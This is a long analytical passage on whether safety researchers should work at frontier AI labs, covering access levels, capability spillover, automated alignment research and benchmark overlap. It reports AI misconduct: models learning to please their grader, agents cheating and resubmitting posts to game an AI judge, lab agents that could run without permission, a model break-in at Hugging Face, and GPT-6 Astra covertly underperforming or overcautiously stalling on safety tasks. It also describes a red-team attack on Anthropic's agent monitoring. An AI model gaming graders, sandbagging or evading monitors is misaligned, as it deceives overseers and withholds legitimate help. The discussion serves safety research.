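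The inequality is just as sensitive to how much safer Anthropic is than its rivals. If the two chances of success were 65% and 60%, staying would be worth only 2.5 points, or two and a half months. This is close to Mowshowitz's objection. He agrees that Anthropic encourages others to race to the top, but thinks its presence also encourages them to race to superintelligence. He also thinks that even the best safety practices at the top are woefully inadequate, and points out that a company can set a good example from second place. Amodei agrees that this works to some extent, so the two could look for safety practices that have spread from labs that were not in the lead.

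### If every lab is replaceable

Suppose three labs are racing, and the race adds 12 points of risk as long as at least one of them continues. If one lab stops, the other two carry on and the risk stays the same, so each lab can truthfully claim that stopping alone would achieve nothing. But if all three stop, the risk falls by 12 points. The effects of the three separate decisions add up to zero, even though the labs together cause all the extra risk.

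The claim is true for each lab only because the other two are continuing, and those two can defend themselves in the same way. Counterfactual impact correctly measures what a lab would achieve by stopping alone, but using it to assign responsibility would leave nobody responsible for a danger that three companies are creating deliberately. The Shapley value, from game theory, divides the harm by averaging what each lab adds over every possible order in which the labs could join the race one at a time. The first lab to join adds all 12 points and the others add none. Each lab comes first in a third of the orders, so each is responsible for four points.

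A lab that uses this defence therefore has a reason to help bring about a joint slowdown, which would remove all 12 points, and critics can check whether it is helping. In June 2026, according to Scientific American, Anthropic proposed a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI and argued that a pause would hold only if all the leading labs took part. In July, 1,224 employees of frontier labs asked the American government to support the tools needed for a coordinated slowdown. Their letter, which appears in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes each company as under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

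Alberto reports that when Amodei called for a slowdown in September, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all expressed support. President Trump rejected the idea, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's response was also hostile. The American companies can no longer plausibly argue that their main domestic rivals refuse even to discuss slowing down. They can still cite opposition from governments, but a critic can ask how hard each company has tried to persuade them.

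## Whether safety progress needs access to the most capable models

Part of Carlsmith's case for Anthropic is that others cannot easily do alignment research on the most capable models. If he is right, much of a careful lab's safety work is irreplaceable, so *q* in the break-even inequality is high and the lab is easier to defend. Someone who thinks researchers can learn nearly as much from models that anyone can download will put *q* much lower. The two sides may also mean different things by "access", which can range from chatting with a released model to deciding whether a company releases it.

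### Levels of access

| Access | What it allows | Safety work that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Giving a released model questions or tasks | Testing how released models behave |
| Fine-tuning | Training a model a little further on chosen examples | Learning how new training changes behaviour |
| Weights | Examining the numbers that determine what a model does | Most interpretability research |
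| Training checkpoints | Comparing copies saved at different stages of training | Tracing when a fault develops |
| Large training jobs | Training a big model by a new method | Checking that a safer method works at full scale |
| Release decisions | Delaying, restricting or cancelling a model | Acting on a danger that someone has found |

These levels are not cumulative. A senior manager may be able to delay a release without handling the weights. A student can download an open-weight model (one whose maker has published the weights), fine-tune it and study its internals, but has no influence over any company. Theorists may not need any of the six levels.

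Open-weight models also give a rough idea of how much a researcher gains from access to a lab's own weights. ChinaTalk puts Chinese models about seven months behind the American frontier, and many of those models are open-weight. A researcher who needs weights, but not any particular company's, may therefore be able to study a given level of capability about seven months earlier by joining a lab, or somewhat earlier than that if the lab has stronger unreleased models.

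Researchers also need information and time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats both as separate from access to the model. An evaluator who cannot see a model's reasoning may mistake a refusal for an inability and miss a dangerous skill. An evaluator with only a few days cannot design new tests or repeat those that went wrong. Apollo Research, which tests AI models from outside the labs, and Britain's AISI each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

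### What recent results required

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) used both a lab's private checkpoints and an open-weight model, so we can compare what each contributed. The study tested whether models learn to seek reward from their grader, the automated process that scores their answers during training. This is hard to detect because a good grader rewards what the developers want anyway. The researchers, from Apollo and OpenAI, fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other learned the reverse. If the two copies then behave differently, each in the way it believes the grader rewards, the model is following the grader.

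Researchers tested copies of OpenAI's o3 model saved during a training run that included no safety training. A late copy broke a promise in order to finish a task 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, but only 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier copy the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points over the course of training. Only OpenAI had these copies, so nobody could have made the comparison without its help.

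The researchers also used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. The unmodified model shifted towards the grader by 33 percentage points on average, and a version trained to cheat on tests shifted by 86 points. Anyone with enough computing power could repeat this experiment. But the researchers deliberately trained that version to cheat, whereas the o3 copies show the tendency growing during a training run meant only to make a model more capable.

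Other researchers have needed less access, or a different kind. METR (2026) used only ordinary programmers' tools to update its trial of how much AI speeds up software developers. Ten developers from the earlier trial and 47 new ones took part. METR concluded that AI probably made them faster by late 2025, but it could not say by how much, because the trial may have missed the developers and tasks that AI helps most. It could estimate how much AI sped up a whole company's progress only after Anthropic let it see internal data.

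In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. According to OpenAI, all of the models were already public. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that both companies relaxed some safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. An ordinary customer therefore could not have repeated everything they did. Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 at least as well aligned as its own models overall, but saw worrying behaviour in GPT-4o, especially when people tried to misuse it.

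Two projects by METR had much deeper access to AI companies. METR's *Updates* records that one of its employees spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly start running without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not yet make such an operation hard to shut down. In its June progress report, METR wrote that the depth of this access let it put an upper bound on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed.

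| Result | Who did the work | Access they used |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of AI on developers' speed (METR, February 2026) | METR | Tools that ordinary programmers use |
| Effect of training a model to cheat (Højmark and colleagues, July 2026) | Apollo and OpenAI | Open weights, fine-tuning |
| Tests of each other's models (OpenAI and Anthropic, August 2025) | Both labs | Public models with some safeguards relaxed |
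| Growth of grader-pleasing in o3 (Højmark and colleagues, July 2026) | Apollo and OpenAI | Private training checkpoints, fine-tuning |
| Weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring (METR, March 2026) | One METR employee | Internal monitoring systems for three weeks |
| Risk from agents inside four companies (METR, May 2026) | METR | Internal models, raw reasoning, private company data |

The six results prove that some useful work needs no help from a lab and that some is impossible without it, but they cannot show how common each kind is or which kind lowers the risk more. METR or Apollo took part in five of the six, and both specialise in testing, so the table covers finding faults much more than fixing them. None of the six tried out a new alignment method at full scale, where large training jobs would matter most. Labs may also keep some of their best safety work private, which would hide evidence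 in favour of working there.

Researchers may also have used more access than they needed. If outsiders later get the same result with open-weight models, the lab's access only gave its researchers a head start. A seven-month head start matters much more to someone who expects dangerous AI in two years than to someone who expects it in 20.

In all six cases, at least some of the researchers worked outside the company whose models or systems they examined. So a project can depend on a lab's models even if some of its researchers don't work there.

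### Working inside a lab

The argument for taking such a job is partly about scale. In *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety at a frontier AI lab*, a researcher about to join a lab's safety team wrote that interpretability seemed to be moving towards larger computations, and that several other kinds of safety research benefit massively from a lab's models and equipment. The researcher also pointed out that an outsider's discovery makes a lab's model safer only if somebody there reads the work, thinks it good enough to change what they are doing, and then uses it. An insider can skip some of those steps, which matters most if time is short.

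However, the same researcher thought that most promising approaches to AI safety began outside the labs, which adopted them later. In a recent example, Redwood Research pioneered AI control, which aims to keep models from doing harm even if they are misaligned. Insiders, by contrast, mostly speed up work that their lab has already chosen. Safety teams also had many more applicants than places, so a lab might lose little if one good candidate went elsewhere.

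Remmelt Ellen, in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, objects that managers can move safety staff onto product work, and that a visible safety team helps a company recruit idealistic engineers and reassure politicians. Ellen also thinks that nobody can invent general ways to contain AI systems as fast as other engineers make them more complex. Access to the most capable models is therefore unlikely to change Ellen's mind, since Ellen would expect the research to fail even with every checkpoint available. The career advisers at 80,000 Hours disagreed, replying that a lab could be the best next step for some of their readers, even in a job outside safety.

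One commenter argued that if safety-minded people refuse jobs at AI labs, less worried people will take them, and each lab's shared beliefs will shift towards theirs. But a researcher who was about to join a lab expected newcomers' views to move towards those of their colleagues, and worried that owning shares in the company would make it harder to think objectively about risk. The researcher also warned that changing a lab's priorities is probably far harder than recruits imagine. In spring 2024, many safety-focused employees, some very senior, left OpenAI after losing confidence that its leaders would give safety enough priority.

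### Bengio's letter and LawZero

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who shared the 2018 Turing Award, addressed his open letter *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He concedes that there are real reasons to stay, particularly that insiders have vastly more information and resources than the public. But he thinks their safety work does not slow the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of releasing the next model. He also distrusts the reasons people give themselves, and writes that for years he believed whatever he needed to believe to keep doing research he loved.

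Bengio therefore agrees with many insiders that access is valuable, but disagrees about what they achieve with it. He invites them to join LawZero, a nonprofit he founded in Montreal in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design.

80,000 Hours' *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (2026) explains Bengio's plan. Developers now train models to imitate people and then to produce answers that people reward, and Bengio thinks both stages give models goals that nobody intended. LawZero's "Scientist AI" would instead learn to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. Its training data would distinguish established facts from things people have merely said. If many people said the Earth was flat, the model would look for the best explanation of why they said so and conclude that they were mistaken. The model could first be used to check other companies' agents by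 estimating the chance that a proposed action will cause harm. Bengio believes LawZero could later turn it into an agent.

LawZero can start without access to frontier models. It plans to train small models from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size. It will also fine-tune open-weight models. Fine-tuning wouldn't provide the mathematical guarantees Bengio hopes for, but it could quickly show whether honesty improves. LawZero would eventually need frontier-scale training runs too, though it would have no shareholders to satisfy. A full-scale version would cost billions. LawZero had raised about $35 million from donors by the spring, and Bengio's letter says Canada and Germany have since committed more than $200 million.

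Critics doubt that the method would work as well in practice as in Bengio's mathematics. They also say frontier models are improving so fast, and cost so much to match, that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter. That worry grew in November, when METR reported how much Anthropic's progress had accelerated. Bengio had already answered in the spring that no approach is guaranteed to work, and that it would be foolish to spend all the money on patching present systems when everyone's lives are at stake.

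This is a good reason to fund LawZero, but it does not settle whether a particular engineer should leave a lab to work there. Suppose she would save the project one month. That month matters only if the project would otherwise finish slightly too late, not if it would finish three years late or three years early. The safety check is a stronger reason to join, because it could be ready long before a full-scale model. But the labs would have to adopt it, so LawZero would still depend on people who can influence what labs release.

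### Access without building the models

A third option is for outside evaluators to study a lab's systems without working for the lab or building their own models. METR's access has grown quickly. When it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before release, it used the model's reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a checklist to judge whether the test results might be misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). By October 2026, six METR employees had computers and desks at Anthropic and could use internal systems much as the company's own risk teams do. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits.

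Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes under this arrangement. It can require METR to remove information in narrow categories Anthropic defined in advance, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified, as Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) explains. Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators keep examiners inside the largest banks. No other evaluator has the same terms yet. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, still needs the company's approval to publish.

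METR has been willing to contradict a company that gives it access. In May 2026, it found that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected, among other things, that the company had relied on a survey too small and too crudely worded to provide much evidence about the overall risk.

METR's independence has limits. It takes no money from AI companies, but it says it uses large amounts of free access to their models. It also depends on their permission, and any of the four companies in its pilot could have withdrawn without METR telling the public. METR admitted that its need for good relations affected which redactions it disputed, and that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solid nor very relevant.

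METR and Redwood had a similar experience when they investigated the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, spread over three visits. They received a fuller set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they pointed out gaps. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that they stood by their findings, but that the fear of discouraging companies from inviting outside reviewers affected how they wrote and edited the report.

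Redaction keeps other experts from helping to interpret the data on Anthropic's acceleration. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure what the data meant, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Secrecy also applies within METR, which says that only the researchers directly involved may know which company's unreleased model they are testing, and that they refer to it by a codename.

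Even perfect access to a model would not make safety tests reliable. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to make test results informative about untested situations.

### Questions for contracts and law

The claim that safety progress needs frontier access combines three questions: whether the work requires a frontier model, whether the researchers must work at a lab, and whether a particularly careful company has to build the model. The o3 experiment required OpenAI's checkpoints, but some of the researchers worked for Apollo, and the model came from OpenAI. The experiment therefore gives little support to the argument that Anthropic must build frontier models for safety researchers to study. Defenders of Anthropic can reply that OpenAI might be less open to outsiders if it weren't competing with Anthropic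 for a reputation for safety.

The question about employment depends largely on contracts, which can change fast. On 5 October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators publish, according to sources who spoke to Reuters. Ten days later, Anthropic announced that it could not veto METR's publications. Anthropic disputes that the sources' account describes all of its negotiations, and OpenAI says it does not want to approve the full text of reports. But Reuters saw a contract that can stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Anyone who says that outsiders can or can't do a certain kind of research should be able to name the contract terms that allow or prevent it.

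Contracts with a lab may not be enough if its employees are afraid to talk. OpenAI dismissed three people in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI’s quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. More than 200 researchers have signed a letter asking for broad access, control over findings, and protection from retaliation.

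Laws could make access less dependent on a company's goodwill, but existing rules are vague. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators might need only to question a model after a minor update, but should be able to examine its internals and fine-tune it after its abilities have increased sharply. The accord that American companies signed at the White House in September calls for them to work with an outside evaluator but does not specify how, and nobody can enforce it. Governments can also take access away. The Trump administration blocked American labs from giving AISI early access to their models until 11 October, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026).

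A law that opened every lab to outside researchers would change the break-even calculation. Suppose outsiders with legal access to other labs could do a third of the safety work that depended on the lab in the earlier example. Then *q* falls from 0.6 to 0.4, and the lab removes 0.2 points of risk instead of 0.3. With *c* still at 1, the break-even value of *r* falls from 0.3 to 0.2. Anthropic has asked for outside evaluation, and the more other labs adopt it, the less Anthropic can use frontier access to justify its own part in the race.

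The engineer with the job offer was attracted by the team's access to the lab's models, but whether she needs the job depends on what she wants to do. If she wants to look for weaknesses in a lab's monitoring, she might get access through METR. If she wants to trace how a fault develops during training, she could look for a joint project like Apollo's. But if she wants to test a new training method on a frontier model, or have a say in whether the company releases the model, she would probably still need the job.

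## Judging a research area by how far it speeds up AI

Even if the engineer can do her interpretability research outside the lab, somebody may use her results to build a stronger model. Capability spillover is the extent to which safety work also makes AI more capable or speeds its development. In the break-even inequality, it is *t*, the number of months by which the work brings dangerous AI forward. For a whole research area, *r* becomes the share of that speedup that would not have happened if safety researchers had left the area alone.

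### Training from human feedback

Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, at first with Amodei as his manager, on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards the answers people prefer. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a language model it had trained with RLHF, and within two months it had about 100 million monthly users. Some people who feared AI concluded that safety researchers had given the industry its first mass-market success. Christiano (2023) defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*.

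He thinks the simplest plausible way to align AI is to have people judge what a model does and train it to do what they judge good. He expected simple versions to have problems, because the consequences of an action are hard to judge and a model might behave well only until it could do something irreversible. But before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to considered even the simple version impractical, so they took little interest in how it would fail. He wanted to get the simple version working so that researchers could study its real failures and try remedies, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge.

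He made a "wild guess" that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied in the comments that the effect was far larger. Habryka credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success, and thought ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft.

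Christiano called the $10 billion figure totally unreasonable, but could accept it once he learned that Habryka was counting $200 billion to $500 billion of AI investment a year, which made it an increase of only 2% to 5%. He then estimated that if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the new money would go disproportionately to companies trying to build human-level AI, and saw a small chance that ChatGPT had transformed the race.

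The table converts these estimates into points of risk, using the two values of *c* (the risk each lost month adds) from the earlier example and counting "a few days" as three days.

| What sped up AI | Whose estimate | Time lost | Points of risk if *c* = 1 | Points of risk if *c* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's work, 2017–2020 | Christiano | 3 days | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Release of ChatGPT | Christiano | 1–4 weeks | 0.2–0.9 | 0.02–0.09 |
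| Release of ChatGPT | Habryka | 8–16 weeks | 1.8–3.7 | 0.18–0.37 |

Habryka's figure is about 20 to 40 times Christiano's three days, but much of that gap exists because Christiano was judging several years of research and Habryka was judging a product. Their estimates for the release of ChatGPT itself differ by a factor of four to eight, and Christiano thought it reasonable to call the release a really destructive decision. Someone could therefore condemn OpenAI for releasing ChatGPT and still approve of the research behind it.

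A critic who blames RLHF research for ChatGPT has to show that ChatGPT would have done much worse without it. Habryka identified this as the likely crux. Christiano thought OpenAI could have got nearly the same effect by training the model to imitate good example conversations. Habryka thought such examples would be much harder to produce and less effective at stopping a chatbot from saying things that embarrass its maker.

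Within weeks, in February 2023, Microsoft released a Bing chatbot that insulted and threatened some of its users. Habryka, relying on an outsider's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, took its behaviour as evidence that the alternative to RLHF did not give a company a product it could sell. Another commenter thought Microsoft had done the training badly, since the chatbot repeated itself in a way that earlier models without RLHF did not. Habryka suggested a bet on whether more training of the same kind would fix the chatbot. The two sides had found a concrete question, but nobody in the discussion knew how Microsoft had trained it.

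Another critic argued that Christiano's work was neutral at best if companies would have developed RLHF anyway. Christiano answered that in most of science, the main effect anyone has is to make something happen sooner. This is a good answer, but it applies to the harm as well as the benefit. If companies would have developed RLHF two years later, then safety researchers gained two years to study it, and the world lost however much time AI development gained from having products earlier. In the inequality, *q* and *r* fall together. Habryka complained that defenders of RLHF had told him both that the work would probably not have happened without them and that a lack of RLHF was not holding products back.

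The benefit turned out smaller than Christiano had hoped. He conceded that most of the follow-up research did not work well on models the size of GPT-3, and that debate would need a model about 100 times larger than he had estimated. He found the most compelling argument against his work's value to be that safety researchers could have waited for companies to build RLHF and spent the time on something that worked at a smaller scale.

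Later evidence has not settled the dispute. Højmark and colleagues found with o3 that models do learn to satisfy the person or program that grades them, so Christiano was right that this kind of training would produce failures worth studying. But researchers could have studied those failures in 2026 no matter who had invented the method. Critics can point out that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came after pretraining. But much of that later training rewards answers that a computer can check, such as correct solutions to mathematical problems, and companies had their own reasons to develop it.

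The remaining disagreement is about *c* in the early 2020s. Christiano thought losing a week then did little harm, because so few people were using the time to reduce the risk. He also thought it might even help if the public became alarmed about AI a week sooner. Habryka feared that having Google and Microsoft in the race would make regulation harder.

### Interpretability

Interpretability research, which studies how a model reaches its answers, might help researchers catch a model deceiving people even when its behaviour looks fine. Engineers might also use what it reveals to build a better model. In April 2023 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who supported interpretability research, urged researchers to stop publishing it if they learned enough to advance the most capable models. Later that month Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan proposed deciding case by case.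 Researchers would first show a few trusted people any findings that might advance capabilities, and publish the rest widely.

Critics had an example of a published safety result contributing to a new model design. In 2022 Anthropic's interpretability researchers described induction heads, parts of a language model that detect when a sequence is repeating and predict that it will continue as before. Later that year a team led from Stanford University used a test based on induction heads to design H3, a type of model meant to process long texts with less computation. It is hard to say how many days this saved, since the team also used a memory test that predated Anthropic's work and might have reached a similar design with that alone.

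Defenders of publication reply that companies have improved their models mainly through more computing power and trial and error, without understanding what happens inside them. If so, interpretability is essential to safety research but not to capabilities research. Defenders also point out that other scientists can't check or extend unpublished work.

Secrecy gives the least protection inside AI labs, where the danger of speeding up AI is greatest. If the engineer's team doesn't publish a finding, safety researchers outside the lab can't use it, but colleagues who train the lab's next model may still hear about it informally. An agreement to keep the team's findings out of training, which was one of her cruxes, would give more protection than a decision not to publish.

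A 2026 experiment at Anthropic gave newer evidence that interpretability tools can improve a model. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe AI agents that looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's unreliable labels. One agent used a probe, a simple detector that reads a model's internal states, to look for a pattern that separates true answers from false ones. The agent then gave more weight to training examples on which the probe and the weak model agreed. The full method closed 93% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong model could achieve.

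A critic can fairly say that a technique for reading a model's internal states made the model more accurate. But the method also used trial and error to find better settings and combined 16 separately trained copies, so the probe may have contributed only a little. Another method, which did not use the strong model's internal states, closed 68% of the gap. The task was also narrow, since the model only judged which of two chat answers people would prefer.

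Neither example suggests that interpretability has sped up AI by months. Someone who accepts that should worry less about the area as a whole and more about particular findings, as Hobbhahn and Chan did. The strongest reason to change that verdict would be a lab reporting that it had used its interpretability team's advice to train a frontier model much more cheaply.

### Using AI to automate alignment research

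The agents in that experiment were an attempt to speed up safety research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) explains that the weak model stands for people and the strong one for an AI smarter than they are. If a weak model can teach a strong one to perform at its best, people might be able to do the same with superintelligence. Each method's score, from 0 to 1, is the share of the performance gap between the two models that it closed.

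Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing results on a forum. They reached 0.97 for about $18,000. The best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which the agents had not worked on. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the results on code worse.

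The success did not carry over to a commercial model. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, the score improved by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. The agents also cheated. On mathematics problems, one found that the most common answer was usually right and had the strong model choose it, ignoring the teacher. The researchers caught and disqualified such entries. Anthropic says it chose this problem because it has a single objective score, which most alignment problems lack.

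In an August follow-up, agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to reduce ten faults, including deception, flattery and power-seeking. According to Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad* (2026), their best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, and the improvements held when researchers applied the methods to larger models. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours working on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had received little alignment training. Its solution closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit of all ten faults, while Anthropic's full process closed 72%. The agents' methods also beat proposals from 28 experienced safety researchers, but the researchers had at most eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

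A safety team outside the labs had a less encouraging experience. Arcadia Impact's *Lessons from building an automated research scaffold* (2026) describes a system in which several AI agents compete to improve their score on a task. The nonprofit's own researchers hardly used it. The agents were very good at building and running well-specified experiments, but poor at interpreting the results and deciding what to study next. The researchers had already done most of the work on a project by the time they had turned it into a score that agents could improve.

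The scores also caused problems. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes a run in which the agents had to collect evidence for a blog post. They discovered that the AI judge's scores varied at random and began resubmitting the same post, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In Arcadia's most successful run, the agents reached the top score immediately. Since they couldn't raise it any further, they invented harder tests and solved the problem the researchers cared about.

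Anthropic's and Arcadia's findings are compatible because Arcadia's researchers spend most of their time on problems without a clear score. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, distinguishes running experiments from conceptual work, such as deciding what "aligned" should mean and how to measure it. He expects AI to automate the experiments first, because they require much the same abilities as capabilities research.

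Critics of this area object that, because of that overlap, better automated alignment researchers would also be better capabilities researchers. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* defends the area by arguing that companies will automate capabilities research whatever safety researchers do, so safety has to keep up.

The two sides need to find out how much of the work in each field a new tool would speed up. Suppose a tool makes experiments ten times faster but doesn't speed up the thinking between them. If experiments take up 70 of every 100 hours in capabilities research but only 30 in safety research, the tool cuts those 100 hours to 37 in capabilities research and 73 in safety research.

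| Who uses the tool | Hours for the same capabilities work | Hours for the same safety work | Safety work done per step in capabilities, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| Capabilities researchers only | 37 | 100 | 37% |
| Both | 37 | 73 | 51% |

If capabilities researchers would have had the tool anyway, safety researchers should use it, because it raises the last figure from 37% to 51%. If capabilities researchers have it only because safety researchers built it, the figure falls from 100% to 51%, and building it was a mistake. So whether capabilities researchers already have the tool matters at least as much as who benefits more from it. Running today's Claude on an alignment problem gives them nothing they lack, but publishing a better way to organise research agents, or training a model in research judgement, might give them something new.

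The difference between the two kinds of research may also be smaller than in the example. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that frontier agents also perform poorly at open-ended AI research in general, and *AI safety isn't so unique* argues that many other fields depend on conceptual breakthroughs and that it is hard to tell whether research in them is valuable. The latter expects companies to put considerable effort into training models to handle these problems, which would speed up both kinds of research.

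Models may also put less effort into safety research. In August 2026, OpenAI's staff noticed that GPT-6 Astra was abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles when they asked for help with safety projects. One researcher using it to study sabotage by AI made no progress for days, then advanced quickly after switching to another model. OpenAI built pairs of programming tasks from the same code, changing only the names, comments and documentation so that one looked like safety research and the other like capabilities research. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* reports that Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety versions and 16% in the capabilities versions. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did almost equally well on both.

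The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* that OpenAI still found a gap of five percentage points after leaving out the cases in which Astra openly refused. The gap fell to 0.75 points only when OpenAI also left out every case in which the model's reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. OpenAI therefore thinks the most likely explanation is excessive caution about tasks that look suspicious, such as training a model to evade monitoring. It found no sign of a deliberate plan to obstruct safety research. If that is right, developers may be able to fix the problem, but until they do, a safety team using such a model gets less help than a capabilities team would, and may wrongly conclude that a good idea does not work.

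In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith thinks there is a real chance of success if people can evaluate research that no experiment can test, prevent or withstand deliberate sabotage by the models, and give the work enough time and computing power. The August study is good evidence that agents can already reduce faults that people know how to measure. Arcadia's experience suggests that agents do not yet help much with faults nobody knows how to measure, which are mostly what worries people who think alignment is very hard. Arcadia Impact wants labs to report separately how much AI speeds up their safety research and their capabilities research. Those figures could change minds on both sides.

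### Measuring the overlap with benchmarks

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is the most systematic attempt to measure how far safety and capability overlap. The title refers to presenting an improvement in capability as progress in safety, as a company might do by training a larger model and advertising its higher score on a test of truthfulness.

The researchers first gave each model a capabilities score. They converted its results on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics to a common scale, then combined them using the weights that made the models' scores differ most (the first principal component). This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in test results among 26 chat models. They then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, 0%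 means they are unrelated, and a negative figure means that more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, used in research on overseeing stronger AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
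| MT-Bench | Giving the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating people alike whatever their age, gender or race | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get past safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

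The capabilities tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Using that as a standard, Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely measured capability. They also found that people could not reliably guess which ones. Two ways of scoring how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy had correlations with capability of 20.1% and 95.5%, because the second also rewards correct answers.

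If a model can score well on MT-Bench just by being more capable, these figures weaken some of the evidence that RLHF made models safer. They do not show that RLHF research sped up AI, because the study shows that capability raises many safety scores but does not measure how much safety research raises capability. It is therefore more useful for checking a claim about *s*, the safety gained, than for estimating *t*.

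The method has other limits. With only 26 models, chance alone could produce a correlation of nearly 40% in either direction, so the figures for Discrim-Eval and Human Jailbreaks may reflect no relationship. A low correlation also doesn't show that a benchmark is good, because a meaningless test would have one too. The models are from 2024 or earlier, and Ren and colleagues warn that the correlations can change as companies adopt new training methods. The study also left out interpretability because it had no well-established benchmarks, so it can't help resolve the second dispute above.

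A more direct test is to measure a model's capabilities before and after applying a safety method. Anthropic did this in the August study and found that the agents' methods reduced the ten faults while largely preserving general capability. That is reassuring about those methods, but testing a model can't detect most of what Habryka objected to in RLHF, which was that a popular product attracted money and competitors.

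### Questions to ask about any research area

Projects within one area can differ greatly, so it often helps to answer these questions for a typical project first and then for the most worrying one.

1. What would have happened if safety researchers had left this work alone, and have you applied the same answer to its benefits and its harms?
2. How could it speed up AI? It might supply a technique, make a product easier to sell, or show competitors that something is possible.
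3. Who can use the results, and do the lab's own capabilities teams see them even if nobody publishes?
4. Do capabilities researchers already have something equally good?
5. Would the safety gain still appear if the model were no more capable than before?
6. Which later safety work depends on this, and does it work on models that exist now?
7. How many days of speed-up would cancel the benefit, and what evidence suggests that the true figure is higher or lower?

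## Scoring cruxes, and the study that tried it

Two people who have worked through questions like these may have a dozen candidate cruxes but time to investigate only two or three. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people predict events, have developed two scores that can help them choose. Value of information is how much one person should expect the answer to a question to change their belief. Value of discrimination is how much the answer should narrow or widen the gap between two people's beliefs. Both scores can handle the case that worried Lewis, in which a person has many reasons for a conclusion and losing any one of them wouldn't overturn it.

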